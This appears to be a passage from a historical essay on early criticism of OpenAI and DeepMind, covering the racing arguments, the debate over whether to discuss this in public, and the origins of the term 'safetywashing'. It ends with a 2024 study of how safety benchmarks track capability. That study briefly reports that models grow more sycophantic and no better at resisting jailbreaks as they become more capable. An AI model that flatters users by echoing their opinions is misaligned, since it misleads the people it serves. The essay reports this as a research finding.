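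In the chat, Yudkowsky gave the reasoning he had left out on Twitter. He called "open AI" something like the worst possible strategy, because it made the situation harder to win while "demonizing" anyone who tried an approach that might work. He was warier of working with OpenAI than with DeepMind because many of the people who understood this had left. He said he would reconsider if OpenAI renamed itself "ClosedAI" and fired everyone who believed in its original mission.

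He treated the time remaining before AGI as a common resource, like a shared fishery. Researchers use some of it up whenever they publish, because their results help everyone else go faster, but publishing earns them status and higher salaries. They use up more with each step from a private result to a public demonstration, then to a paper, the code and finally the trained model. He wanted labs to promote people who made discoveries and kept them quiet.

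The time matters because he expected AGI to spread within a few years of its creation. DeepMind might build it first and hold it back until it was safe. Another group would have it about a year later, and if that group was Anthropic, it might hold back too. A year or so after that, Facebook, hobbyists and several intelligence agencies would have it, and one of them would run it at full power. The careful developers would therefore have about two years to solve alignment. He thought a lab could not protect those two years by becoming secretive at the last moment, because almost everything a rival needed would already be public. Sutskever had proposed roughly that plan to Musk in a 2016 email, which was still private at the time.

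The tweet and the chat are in some tension. In the chat, Yudkowsky said the main problem was technical, and that everybody would still die even if the labs cooperated far better than they did. If survival was already so unlikely, OpenAI cannot have reduced the odds by much. But he also thought people should prepare for a "miracle", meaning some development that his picture of the world did not allow for, and a lab would need time and secrecy to use one. If the chance of a miracle was 10%, and the lost time halved the chance of using it, the launch would have lowered humanity's chance of survival by five percentage points. That is half of the total, which by his way of counting would still be an enormous loss.

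His claim about lost cooperation is harder to support. Alexander also recalled, years later, that in the early 2010s everyone was trying to avoid an AI race. FHI's warmth toward DeepMind in 2015 fits this memory, but Altman's message to Musk that May shows that he already wanted someone to beat Google before OpenAI existed. One reader doubted that the labs would have cooperated much over the next six years anyway. Another thought cooperation would be harder on AI than on nuclear weapons, carbon emissions and vaccines, where countries just about manage it, because AI was cheaper to develop, moved faster and offered a larger strategic advantage.

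Another LessWrong user blamed Musk for acting before talking to anybody. Someone pointed out in reply that Altman had held a dinner in Menlo Park months before the launch, where Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano discussed the idea with Musk, Brockman and Sutskever. The community would come to admire Amodei, Olah and Christiano for their work on safety.

### The call for alarm on the Effective Altruism Forum

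That autumn a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum took up Yudkowsky's remarks and asked why effective altruists were not "freaking out" about OpenAI, and what would alarm them if GPT-3 had not. The writer quoted Altman saying that OpenAI was directed more at making a good event happen than at preventing a bad one, and listed four things that a frightened person might do:

- Stop giving OpenAI money.
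- Stop endorsing its jobs outside safety, which 80,000 Hours was still advertising.
- Organise Microsoft's employees to cut off its funding and computing power, as Google's employees had organised against military contracts.
- Persuade other AI organisations not to hire anyone who still worked at OpenAI in a non-safety role after January 2022.

The writer asked why nobody was advocating these steps, but did not advocate them either. Of the four, the third would probably have had the most effect, because OpenAI relied on Microsoft for its cloud computing. The first came too late, since Open Philanthropy's three-year grant of 2017 had already ended. The fourth, a threatened boycott, might have backfired, because although it would have given people a reason to leave before the deadline, anyone who missed it would have had fewer places to go and more reason to stay.

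The writer also misdated the post's main piece of evidence, thinking that OpenAI's safety researchers had left in a mass exodus in May 2021. Most of the departures came between December 2020 and February 2021, and Anthropic announced itself in May, so OpenAI had had most of a year to replace people by the time of the post. A commenter mentioned that Jan Leike had joined and was running an alignment team, and the writer accepted this as at least part of the answer. The writer also wondered whether people were relying on Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, which he gave up that year.

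Yudkowsky had criticised the launch of OpenAI, but the writer applied his reasoning to the whole effort to publicise AI risk. If concern about AI had led people to found OpenAI, and OpenAI had done so much harm, that might outweigh everything good the movement had achieved. One commenter rightly called this a basic misreading of what Yudkowsky meant. But the idea itself had a respectable source. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, Alexander Berger, co-head of Open Philanthropy, had passed on a suggestion from Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science. Nielsen thought that one of the largest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to help create DeepMind and OpenAI, and to speed up AI in general.

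Berger said this was one way well-meant warnings could have done harm, and that he had not seen the community give it much attention. He did not say that Nielsen was right, or that the result was clearly bad. It was still a considerable admission from someone who helped to run OpenAI's early funder, and it extends the racing charge from the labs to the people who had warned about AI in the first place.

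Part of Nielsen's view has decent evidence behind it. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had been an early LessWrong user and had given talks on the danger of AGI before starting the company. OpenAI's founders had also written about that danger. This suggests that the community's ideas helped to motivate people in both labs, though it doesn't prove that either lab would not have existed without the community.

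Whether that was bad depends on who would have led the field otherwise. One LessWrong reader had expected ten years earlier that AGI would come from finance or from an indifferent company such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook, and considered DeepMind and OpenAI a clear improvement. The comparison is less comforting because Google owned DeepMind and Microsoft was paying for OpenAI's computers.

Other replies compared OpenAI with the rest of the industry. One commenter thought it might be more careful than most machine-learning groups, though still not careful enough, and asked whether Google Brain had a safety team. Another named Vicarious and Numenta, two companies that were explicitly trying to build AGI and did no safety research. These are fair points about where to direct criticism, but they are less useful as a defence of OpenAI, because a leading lab can do more to start a race, even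 if it is careful, than a careless lab far behind.

### Kokotajlo's three mechanisms

A LessWrong user had quoted Yudkowsky's tweet and asked what had happened to the spirit of cooperation. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later joined OpenAI, gave the most detailed answer. He thought developers would need to slow down as they got close to AGI, but would not if they were racing. In his view, OpenAI had made this problem worse in three ways.

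The first was a norm of openness. Kokotajlo argued that OpenAI had led more people to believe that researchers should share everything, and to disapprove of anyone who withheld a method or a trained model. He argued that if this attitude lasted, whoever was building AGI would face pressure from inside and outside to publish just when caution mattered most. A supporter of open-source AI objected that OpenAI no longer released anything except marketing. Kokotajlo replied that its earlier work had already done the damage by winning people over and bringing new groups into the field.

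He thought open-source AI was probably harmful, but he was not certain. Another comment in the thread suggests that OpenAI's later restrictions had some of the same effect as its openness. When OpenAI tightened its rules for GPT-3, many players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on the model, moved to alternatives based on GPT-J, a free model they could run themselves.

Kokotajlo's second mechanism was that OpenAI had given the world two leading AGI labs instead of one, and two are much harder to coordinate. A single leader can slow down without anybody's agreement, while two labs need one agreement and five need ten if every pair has to trust each other. He admitted that more labs would plausibly have appeared before the crucial period anyway, which makes OpenAI's contribution smaller. He also did not think DeepMind was much better. He wrote that if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then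 founded DeepMind, that would have been about as bad or slightly worse.

The third was public knowledge of scaling. OpenAI had published scaling laws and the methods behind GPT, which showed other companies what to build and investors how they might profit from it. Kokotajlo expected this to bring AGI sooner and to increase the number of developers who would have to cooperate. Here too, he thought somebody would have made the discovery eventually, but that OpenAI had sped it up.

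In his history, Ngo originally criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back OpenAI's scaling laws paper. Commenters on *What just happened?* told him that OpenAI had kept it private for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo withdrew the criticism, though he still found it odd that a team could publish a paper against its leader's wishes.

Researchers who changed labs also took knowledge with them. DeepMind's leaders believed that an AI would have to learn in something like a body, in a simulated world, and they paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019. According to a passage Ngo quotes from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He could not tell his new colleagues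 about them, but he urged them to step up their efforts. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

This supports Kokotajlo's claim that OpenAI sped up its main rival, since DeepMind had been following a different path. It also weakens the idea that secrecy would have prevented the harm, because a lab that withholds a paper still can't stop a researcher from taking a good sense of what works to a competitor.

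A reader who described themselves as on the margins of the field replied to Kokotajlo that nobody could have stopped the race. They had long seen it as out of control, with more competitors than anyone could list, and asked whether GPT-3 was really a different kind of escalation from DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. They would have preferred a lab to promise serious work on alignment rather than vaguely promise to go slowly. Kokotajlo conceded that if a race was inevitable, founding OpenAI might not have been a bad thing, but he was not persuaded that one was. OpenAI's safety researchers did not settle the matter for him either, because most had since quit and they could probably have found jobs at DeepMind instead.

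Another reader defended openness as a way to reduce racing. A lab that doesn't know how far ahead its rivals are has a strong reason to hurry. If it knows that its rivals always publish, it can be sure of catching up within weeks or months, so it can spend time on alignment. The reader compared this with US–Russian arms-reduction treaties, which depended on each side being able to check what the other was doing.

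Kokotajlo agreed that the leading developers should share information with one another when AGI was very near, but he objected to sharing it with everybody because that would create many more contenders. The reader answered that trust takes years to build, and that a lab unwilling to trust someone with GPT-3 would never trust them with AGI. Kokotajlo replied that a lab could decline to release GPT-3 to the whole world because at least one person somewhere should not have it, without distrusting DeepMind or Anthropic.

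He seems to have the stronger argument here, and the treaty comparison supports it. Inspectors from the two countries counted each other's missiles, but neither government published its warhead designs. The reader's point about timing is still good, because labs that have never exchanged anything sensitive are unlikely to start in the last few months. OpenAI and DeepMind had published some safety research together in 2017, but that was very different from sharing their most valuable results.

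### Arguments for keeping the matter private

Much of the LessWrong thread was about whether to have the conversation. The user who started it was unsure about publicly debating whether someone had accidentally increased existential risk, and thought raising it on Twitter without warning was unlikely to be the best way. Lincoln Quirk voted against any discussion in public forums. He thought it would not change what OpenAI did but could create the conditions for a culture war. A similar argument in the thread was that forum users did not understand OpenAI's plans or incentives, so their proposals would probably be useless to it.

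After voters pushed Quirk's comment down to a score of minus two, another reader objected that a substantive view deserved to stay visible. But that reader disagreed with Quirk about the effects of public criticism, arguing that many people who cared about alignment read LessWrong, and that what they read there might change whether they worked for OpenAI or cooperated with it.

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning techniques to many people in the community, had once held a view closer to Quirk's. She had behaved as though there were a "benevolent conspiracy" of sensible people who worked out which conversations would help and which would do damage. By 2021 she believed in it less. She had also concluded that the community had no working private forums that spanned several organisations and kept a record, as a comment thread does, so people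 had to think the problem through in public. She agreed that a culture war would be harmful and suggested that people try unusually hard not to treat arguments as weapons.

Her point answers Quirk's directly, because his preference for private talks makes sense only if somebody is having them. It also fits Yudkowsky's September chat, since people who felt free to speak would hardly have needed the anonymity it gave them. His guests wrote anonymously by default, and neither he nor MIRI could tell which of them had sent a message.

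An OpenAI employee of more than five years agreed with Salamon. The employee wanted public conversations about what might raise existential risk, including OpenAI's own actions, although such conversations had made them "deeply uncomfortable and anxious countless times" and they had seen newer colleagues suffer in the same way. They were less hopeful about discussing what one technology executive thought of another.

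The strongest objection on the Effective Altruism Forum was about cooperation. One commenter thought that both the post and Yudkowsky's tweets were probably harmful, because OpenAI was among the world's leading labs, Musk might be one of the largest private funders of AI research, and the community needed the goodwill of both. The commenter argued that careless criticism could offend them as much as careful criticism, but was much less likely to do any good. Anyone who might cause offence should therefore do more research than usual, the commenter said, and could start by asking the people who had left OpenAI what their departures meant.

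The poster replied sarcastically that the answer was evidently to avoid antagonising "our new overlords", but took the advice. After about an hour of searching, they found public email addresses for only five of the people who had recently left. They emailed all five and set up an anonymous form. Irving then commented that the poster was unlikely to get any statement beyond his own, because people who had worked inside OpenAI and come away with a negative impression felt "both constrained and conflicted". He was one of them. His conflict of interest was that he now worked for DeepMind, but he did not say what constrained him.

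Irving's short comment is some of the best evidence about the silence, since it was written at the time by someone in a position to know. It also shows why it was so hard to meet the commenter's standard that outsiders learn the facts before criticising OpenAI. Those who knew the facts could not discuss them, or worked for a competitor and so had a reason to be biased.

DeepMind also restricted what its employees could say, according to a former member of its communications and policy staff who commented on *What just happened?*. The commenter recalled that from 2018 the company monitored everything employees said in public. Researchers who were asked about existential risk were supposed to reply that such alarm came from science fiction, then turn to medicine or climate. Relaxing this rule took months of internal argument. The commenter blamed middle managers who did not realise that AGI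 might be near, rather than the company's leaders. They also remembered that employees could gain status by voicing a vague distrust of other labs, but said their training still kept them from saying more about it.

This person was relying on memory and describing rules about AI risk in general, not about criticising OpenAI. But the rules would still have affected the debate, because a DeepMind researcher who could not say publicly that AGI was dangerous could hardly explain why a second lab made it more dangerous.

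### Ngo's explanation and the people who disputed it

Ngo puts most of the blame on the critics' own psychology. In *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers were extremely afraid of criticising powerful people. He says their habit of assuming that others were honestly mistaken kept them from saying openly when someone was fooling themselves or lying. He adds that they justified their work by its expected effect on the world, and that because nobody can check what would have happened otherwise, they could easily find an argument for whatever they already wanted to do.

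He counts himself among them. When he reread Shimi's 2020 question about OpenAI, he found that he had given it a strong downvote, which carries extra weight. He thinks he downvoted it because he was scared that the community would alienate OpenAI, and he is horrified by how "sycophantic" he was. He joined OpenAI in 2021 and admits that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of the reason.

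The vote is a fact, but Ngo is recalling the motive from memory and offers it only as what he thinks happened. His account is believable because it embarrasses him and because the commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had openly used the same argument in 2021. It shows how readers who were afraid of a criticism could make it less visible to everyone else, so that the public record looked more favourable to OpenAI than opinion was.

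Ngo's argument is weaker when it comes to Christiano, whom he singles out because of his influence. He understands that Christiano opposed scaling up language models inside OpenAI, but says he can't find any critical public statement from Christiano's time there. In fact, Christiano had told Hoffman in 2017 that OpenAI was not investing much in alignment. The criticism was mild and came in the middle of a defence, but it is in a thread that Ngo himself recommends. Ngo still makes a good underlying point, that not criticising an employer is normal but becomes a problem when outsiders trust the employer because a respected person works there and has not complained.

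He also lists the notable discussions of OpenAI before ChatGPT: Alexander's essay, Hoffman's post, Shimi's question and a partial defence by Jacob Hilton. He omits both autumn 2021 threads. The community had therefore argued about OpenAI in public more than he remembers, and some participants in 2021 had already identified the fear and the conflicts of interest he describes.

Several readers gave other explanations for the silence. One thought that many people in AI safety were more excited by AI than repelled by it. LessWrong had grown out of a movement that hoped a superintelligence would cure death, and people who still hoped for that were slow to say nobody should build one. An OpenAI researcher remembered arguing with colleagues at the time that some of their justifications were obviously wrong, and felt mainly vindicated. If so, some of the apparent silence was disagreement that stayed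 within the company.

Sam Marks of Anthropic accepted that he was following much the same policy as Christiano and Leike, and that he should stop if it had made things worse. He did not think Ngo had shown this. He thought alignment research might deserve some credit for current AI systems being far less harmful than they could be. Ngo answered that he could not reliably calculate the overall effect either, but was more confident that people had deceived themselves. Another reader found this unsatisfactory, because the researchers had always accepted that they would speed AI up somewhat and had claimed that the benefits were larger. Ngo would have to weigh those benefits against the speed-up to show that they had reasoned badly by their own standards.

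That objection seems right about the racing charge, which is a claim about effects. Ngo's case is closer to the misrepresentation charge, where evidence about motives counts for more. But it is hard to prove that thousands of people's stated reasons were not their real ones.

Marks also has a principled reason for not joining such disputes. He writes publicly about subjects he has expertise in, and does not denounce or promote groups, so that readers can take his words at face value rather than suspect a move in a power struggle. The rule is sensible for one researcher, but if everyone at the labs followed it, outsiders who wanted to judge a lab would again have to email strangers, as the writer on the Effective Altruism Forum did in 2021.

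Ngo wants people to give up money and prestige when their integrity requires it. Jan Kulveit, who works with the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, doubted that this remedy would last. In early 2023 his group noticed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking, and deliberately did not publish them. The group got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo replied that a small community that gave credit for such decisions would achieve more in the long run.

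Kulveit's other example was Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for standing up to OpenAI. People listened to Kokotajlo's warnings partly because he had worked there. Kulveit argued that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo would have refused to join and would have struggled to get noticed. Kokotajlo's 2021 comments partly support this. He publicly set out his objections to OpenAI before he worked there, in one of the two threads that Ngo's list leaves out.

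## How the early doubts relate to the word "safetywashing"

The critics of 2015 to 2021 had no agreed name for the practice of using the language of safety to make a lab look better than it is. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) proposed one on LessWrong on 1 July 2022, less than a year after the argument over Yudkowsky's tweets. A few of the earlier complaints described the same practice, but most were about speed and competition, through which a lab can do harm even if it describes itself honestly.

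### Scholl's proposal

Scholl began with the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. He wrote that Chevron spends little on the preserve but many millions on television advertisements promoting it, though he warned that his source, a book hostile to such companies, might be misleading about this. Environmentalists call this practice greenwashing, which Scholl defined as companies misleadingly portraying themselves or their products as "more environmentally-friendly than they are".

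Scholl then applied the definition to AI, arguing that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to misleadingly portray themselves or their projects as "more alignment-friendly than they are". He guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels are mildly good for the environment, and he was sure that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. By analogy, an AI project could do some good and still count as safetywashing.

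Scholl's only example was a new company that wanted to train neural networks to use every API in the world. An API is an interface through which one program gives instructions to another. The company called its plan the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, the work would collect feedback about what people prefer, and people also often wish AI could act in the physical world, which is easier for a system that can use all the APIs. He guessed that the project would make AGI harder to keep safe, but he had not spoken to anyone there and knew only what was on its website.

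The post does not mention OpenAI or Anthropic. In a comment, Scholl worried that people take capabilities work to be good for safety just because an organisation's leaders "pay lip service" to the subject, even when the organisation spends a small fraction of its resources on safety and is trying to advance the state of the art. He again named nobody, but Hoffman could have written the same about OpenAI in 2017.

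He wanted a new word because a good name makes something easier to notice, and people can more easily avoid what they notice. In the top comment, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks recommended as a remedy a questionnaire that authors attach to a paper to explain how it reduces existential risk. Another reader thought this would make things worse. In one such form, researchers had claimed that better forecasting would help political leaders cope with a turbulent world, and the reader pointed out that almost any AI paper could claim a benefit that vague. Someone who worked for Hendrycks replied that researchers were already making such claims to funders in conversation, and that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to attack.

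### Alexander's comparison and Vaintrob's definition

Five weeks after Scholl's post, Alexander published an essay whose text accompanies Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022). He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community". Exxon would work on "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace on "fossil fuel safety". They would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

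Alexander thought AI already worked like this, since two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest capabilities companies. He granted that the people there probably saw safety and capabilities work as complementary, like keeping aeroplanes from crashing and building them. But many people in AI safety believed the best hope was to delay superintelligence until somebody knew how to align it. He suggested it might make sense for them to glare a little at a friend who goes into capabilities research, or to campaign for regulation.

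This complaint differs from Scholl's. In Alexander's analogy, nobody in the fossil fuel community is pretending to be anything, and Thunberg, the coal baron, knows that she sells coal. Alexander had also been generous about motives in his 2015 Slate Star Codex essay, but his target had since shifted from a lab's policy on publishing to the community's friendliness with the labs. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply from AI Impacts, offered another reason for that friendliness. Safety and capabilities researchers both want a technological utopia and see AI as the best tool for building it, whereas oil companies and environmentalists have no such shared goal.

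The second full statement of the idea came in January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum. Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, defined the practice as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is not the case. She listed things a company might do:

- Choose an approach to safety that suits it and concentrate on that.
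- Say "safety" when it means that its AI is unbiased or inoffensive.
- Publicise a safety team without giving it much power.
- Promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy.

The last item doesn't really belong, since a company that mocks safety concerns is not posing as safe. The others could all apply to a large lab. Vaintrob's definition covers a company's priorities as a whole, while Scholl's example was one project with a silly justification. Vaintrob feared that people would take harmful jobs or fund harmful companies by mistake, and that companies would have less reason to earn the safety label if they could get it without effort.

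A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* immediately applied the idea to two leading labs, DeepMind and OpenAI. The commenter thought that what had happened with them was worse than safetywashing, because the mere existence of their safety teams had placated the people most worried about extinction.

### Older words for the same complaint

Before he posted, Scholl searched LessWrong and Google for the word and found little. However, people outside the existential-risk community already had several names for the complaint.

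The best known was "ethics washing". Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited it to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner argued that companies and governments were offering ethics as an easy alternative to law, and one of his examples was DeepMind. A member of its ethics team had repeatedly stressed on a conference panel how ethically the company behaved, but she blamed the British government when DeepMind received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. People were therefore using the metaphor against a leading AGI lab four years before Scholl's post, though over patients' privacy rather than extinction.

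Wagner also proposed criteria for telling serious commitments from empty ones. They include letting outsiders take part early, accepting independent oversight, explaining decisions, and stating what happens when a company's principles conflict with the law. Outsiders can check most of these without knowing anyone's motives, which isn't possible with Scholl's definition. In the same year, MIT Media Lab's *Beware corporate machinewashing of AI* used the term "machinewashing" for publicity that creates an illusion of change "without the verifiable reality".

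In April 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger criticized the European Commission's new AI ethics guidelines, which he had helped write. In an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (*"Ethics washing" made in Europe*), he called them a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject. He told Times Higher Education that corporations had created an "industry" of ethics washing (*Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation*, 2019).

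Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who worried about AI risk and had worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines, publicly endorsed Metzinger's remarks about "ethical white-washing" in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). So the vocabulary was available to the existential-risk community three years before Scholl wrote. However, Häggström was discussing industry's influence on a European committee, not a safety-branded lab.

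The closest dated example to "safetywashing" from before July 2022 is a remark about OpenAI in which the speaker considered the charge of washing and decided against it. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of tools for testing whether a learning system keeps to safety rules. About two years later Mike Cook, an AI researcher in London, told the reporter for VentureBeat's *The limitations of AI safety tools* that it felt less like "ethics washing" than "maybe wishful thinking". He pointed out that a self-driving car told to avoid collisions might still drive two centimetres from other cars.

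A reader told Scholl that "safety-washing" had been common among the AI ethics researchers they worked with in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps in private chats. This is plausible, but the reader was recalling it at least five years later and could easily have confused it with "ethics washing", which was spreading in the same circles at the time. Nobody in the thread gave a dated example.

A close variant of the word is older. According to SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Are wellbeing programs "safe washing" their OHS performance?* (2024), Sharron O'Neill, Jack Flanagan and Kevin Clarke introduced "safewash" in a 2016 paper on how companies report workplace safety to investors. Construction-industry researchers later adopted Scholl's spelling, apparently for their own reasons. *Safetywashing*, a study of 106 news articles about building sites in India, defines the term as promoting safety practices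 without fully disclosing negative information.

### How well the three charges fit

A case counts as safetywashing in Scholl's or Vaintrob's sense only if somebody has a false impression about safety, somebody gains from it, and the impression comes from how the person or company presents itself. The table compares the three early charges with these criteria.

| Charge | Does it need a false impression? | Who gains | Who is misled |
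|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | No | Possibly the lab, if it wins | Nobody need be |
| Diversion | Only in some versions | The lab, in money and recruits | Donors and newcomers to the field |
| Misrepresentation | Yes | The lab, in trust and freedom to act | The public, staff, funders or officials |

The racing charge, the most common of the three, does not fit the word "safetywashing". The danger in the 2013 race model does not depend on whether the teams are honest, and Kokotajlo's three mechanisms would have done just as much harm if OpenAI had described itself accurately. Alexander's case against open publication and Yudkowsky's verdict on the launch don't depend on dishonesty either.

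Diverting resources away from alignment only sometimes involves deception. A donor who gives to a capabilities lab believing it is a safety charity has been deceived, but a researcher who leaves MIRI for a better salary has not.

Hoffman's 2017 worry about AI safety's public image was of the second kind. In the comments under his article, he complained more specifically that OpenAI was watering down the idea of safety by implying that wide access to AI was a safety measure. If MIRI was right about how hard alignment is, he wrote, "people will work on the easier problem and call it the harder one". His complaint involves a false impression, a lab that gains from it, and an audience of donors and recruits.

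Even so, his remark about the public image is not quite an accusation of safetywashing, because the false impression could have arisen simply from OpenAI's size and fame. He also suggested that OpenAI might just be after the "Good Guys AI" brand, which would supply the missing motive. That suggestion is the closest anyone came in those years to describing a safety-branded lab as safetywashing, but it was in a comment that probably few people read.

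Bostrom had come about as close to the idea in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, with his remark about established researchers who rebrand their old work as AI safety. Scholl's definition fits them well because it is about people who relabel their own projects, so this part of the idea did not depend on the labs.

The charge of misrepresentation fits the word "safetywashing" best, but the early critics made it least often and with the least evidence. Karen Hao's reporting in 2020 was the main exception. OpenAI's 2018 testimony to Congress and Anthropic's launch announcement also weaken the charge, since both were open about capabilities research. To accuse either lab of safetywashing in that period, a critic would need to identify a specific misleading claim, because it was already public that these safety-branded labs were building frontier AI.

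### Resemblance and influence

Scholl's post cites none of the early critics. Its two footnotes concern Chevron and the API company. Vaintrob linked to a later essay by Alexander about companies that cannot control their AIs, and to a Forbes article on "AI Ethics washing", but not to Hoffman, Shimi or the 2021 threads.

She also discovered Scholl's post only after drafting her own, so two people arrived at nearly the same word within about six months, both by analogy with "greenwashing". This suggests that the analogy was enough to produce the word, which Scholl called "a fairly natural riff". Both wrote on forums where the old arguments about OpenAI were well known, so those arguments may have influenced them without acknowledgement, but there is no documentary evidence of this.

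The word's later spread is easier to trace. GreaterWrong, a site that shows LessWrong posts in another format, lists pages that link to *Safetywashing*, including a comment on the launch of Musk's company xAI in July 2023 and a March 2026 post against AI evaluation regimes. Its list for *Beware safety-washing* includes comments on OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023 and on the resignations of Sutskever and Jan Leike in 2024, as well as the 2025 essay that called Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". The documented influence is therefore the word's effect on later criticism of the labs. A reader who learns about 2017 or 2021 from an essay like that may well conclude that the early doubters were accusing the labs of bad faith, when most of them took care not to.

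Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in a review of Scholl's post that he had used the word "safetywashing" at least once every week or two over the previous year, but didn't know whether he had learned it from the post. Hendrycks has a clearer link to the post. He commented on it in 2022, and two years later he supplied the idea for a study that gave the word a second meaning.

### The benchmark study

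*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word to mean misrepresenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. The paper examines how many of the standard tests of AI safety, known as benchmarks, make this easy.

The researchers first gave each model a single capability score by combining its results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weights that best separate the models from one another. The score captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which have had no training as chatbots. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is reversed.

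The results for chat models varied widely. The table gives a selection, with the scores arranged so that higher always means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
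| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round a model's rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA tracked capability more closely than many tests designed to measure it. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A company could raise its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model, and then announce progress on safety.

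One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen unintentionally. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, combines calibration with a term that depends on accuracy. It gives the first model 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) and the second 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4). Anyone using it to compare calibration would report that the first model is better calibrated, when it is only more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

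A high correlation shows that a benchmark is open to abuse, not that anybody has abused it. It also can't be used to judge a particular technique. If two teams train equally capable models and one finds a method that makes its model more truthful, that is real progress, even if it is measured with TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues accepted that researchers could hold the model constant in this way, but thought norms for doing so had usually been too weak. They cited Google DeepMind, which had used one half of a bias benchmark as a safety measure although the benchmark's creators had included that half only for contrast.

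The study also bears on a 2017 exchange between Hoffman and Christiano. Hoffman said that if ordinary machine-learning methods were enough to make AI safe, "AI Safety" would not need to be a separate thing, because it would just be part of capabilities research. Christiano asked why that should be true. Hoffman now looks right about truthfulness, which improves as models become more capable, but wrong about sycophancy, which got worse, and resistance to jailbreaks, which did not improve, so somebody has to work on those two problems separately. The results also give some support to the reader who in 2022 classed InstructGPT as mainly capabilities research, since tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences turned out to largely measure its capability.

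### Whether sincere people can safetywash

Ren and colleagues suggested three ways in which safetywashing comes about. People assume that work by a famous safety researcher must be safety work, companies want good publicity, and academics describe capabilities research as safety research to win grants. Only the second closely resembles Chevron's butterfly advertisements, and the first doesn't require dishonesty. Ren and colleagues wrote that people can exploit the vagueness of "AI safety" "intentionally or not".

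Scholl's readers had raised the same possibility in 2022. One, writing as MathiasKB, had left a well-paid job to become a policy trainee working on AI in the European Parliament. MathiasKB had come to think that they had really been trying to "do something which looks like contributing to AI safety", with only a strained account of how it would lead to safe AI. They thought most people they met in AI policy were making similar mistakes. Another reader found it hard to imagine a smart person falling for the API company's argument, and expected safetywashing to work mainly on politicians and the public. This reader also expected it to help capabilities researchers live with their own misgivings, in which case the researchers may be deceiving themselves.

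A more recent argument on LessWrong, about a research fellowship run by Anthropic, was over whether safetywashing requires intent. A critic used the word for safety research that an AGI company's financial and reputational interests have skewed, so that its mistakes tend to favor the company, though the researchers might be unaware of it. A defender of the fellowship answered that at least four of the six projects were aimed at safety and that the mentors cared about it. The defender thought that safetywashing requires intent, and that "accidental safetywashing" made no more sense than accidental first-degree murder. The critic replied that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheming either.

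The critic has the stronger historical case, given the towel signs in Scholl's original post. But the broader meaning is harder to check. An outsider can compare a company's website with its actions, but it is very hard to show that an unconscious motive explains someone's choice of research topic, as the critic admitted.

The choice of meaning also changes which early doubts count as precursors. If safetywashing requires intent, hardly any do, because the critics usually conceded that the labs' founders meant well, and Shimi even added "unintentionally" to the title of his question. If it doesn't, the best precursor may be Sarah Constantin rather than Hoffman. Her warning about a seductive idea rested on a point about incentives, that people want to believe important problems require "no sacrifice of professional success". She was describing honest people whose careers made a convenient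 belief attractive, and the critic of the fellowship had nearly the same thing in mind.

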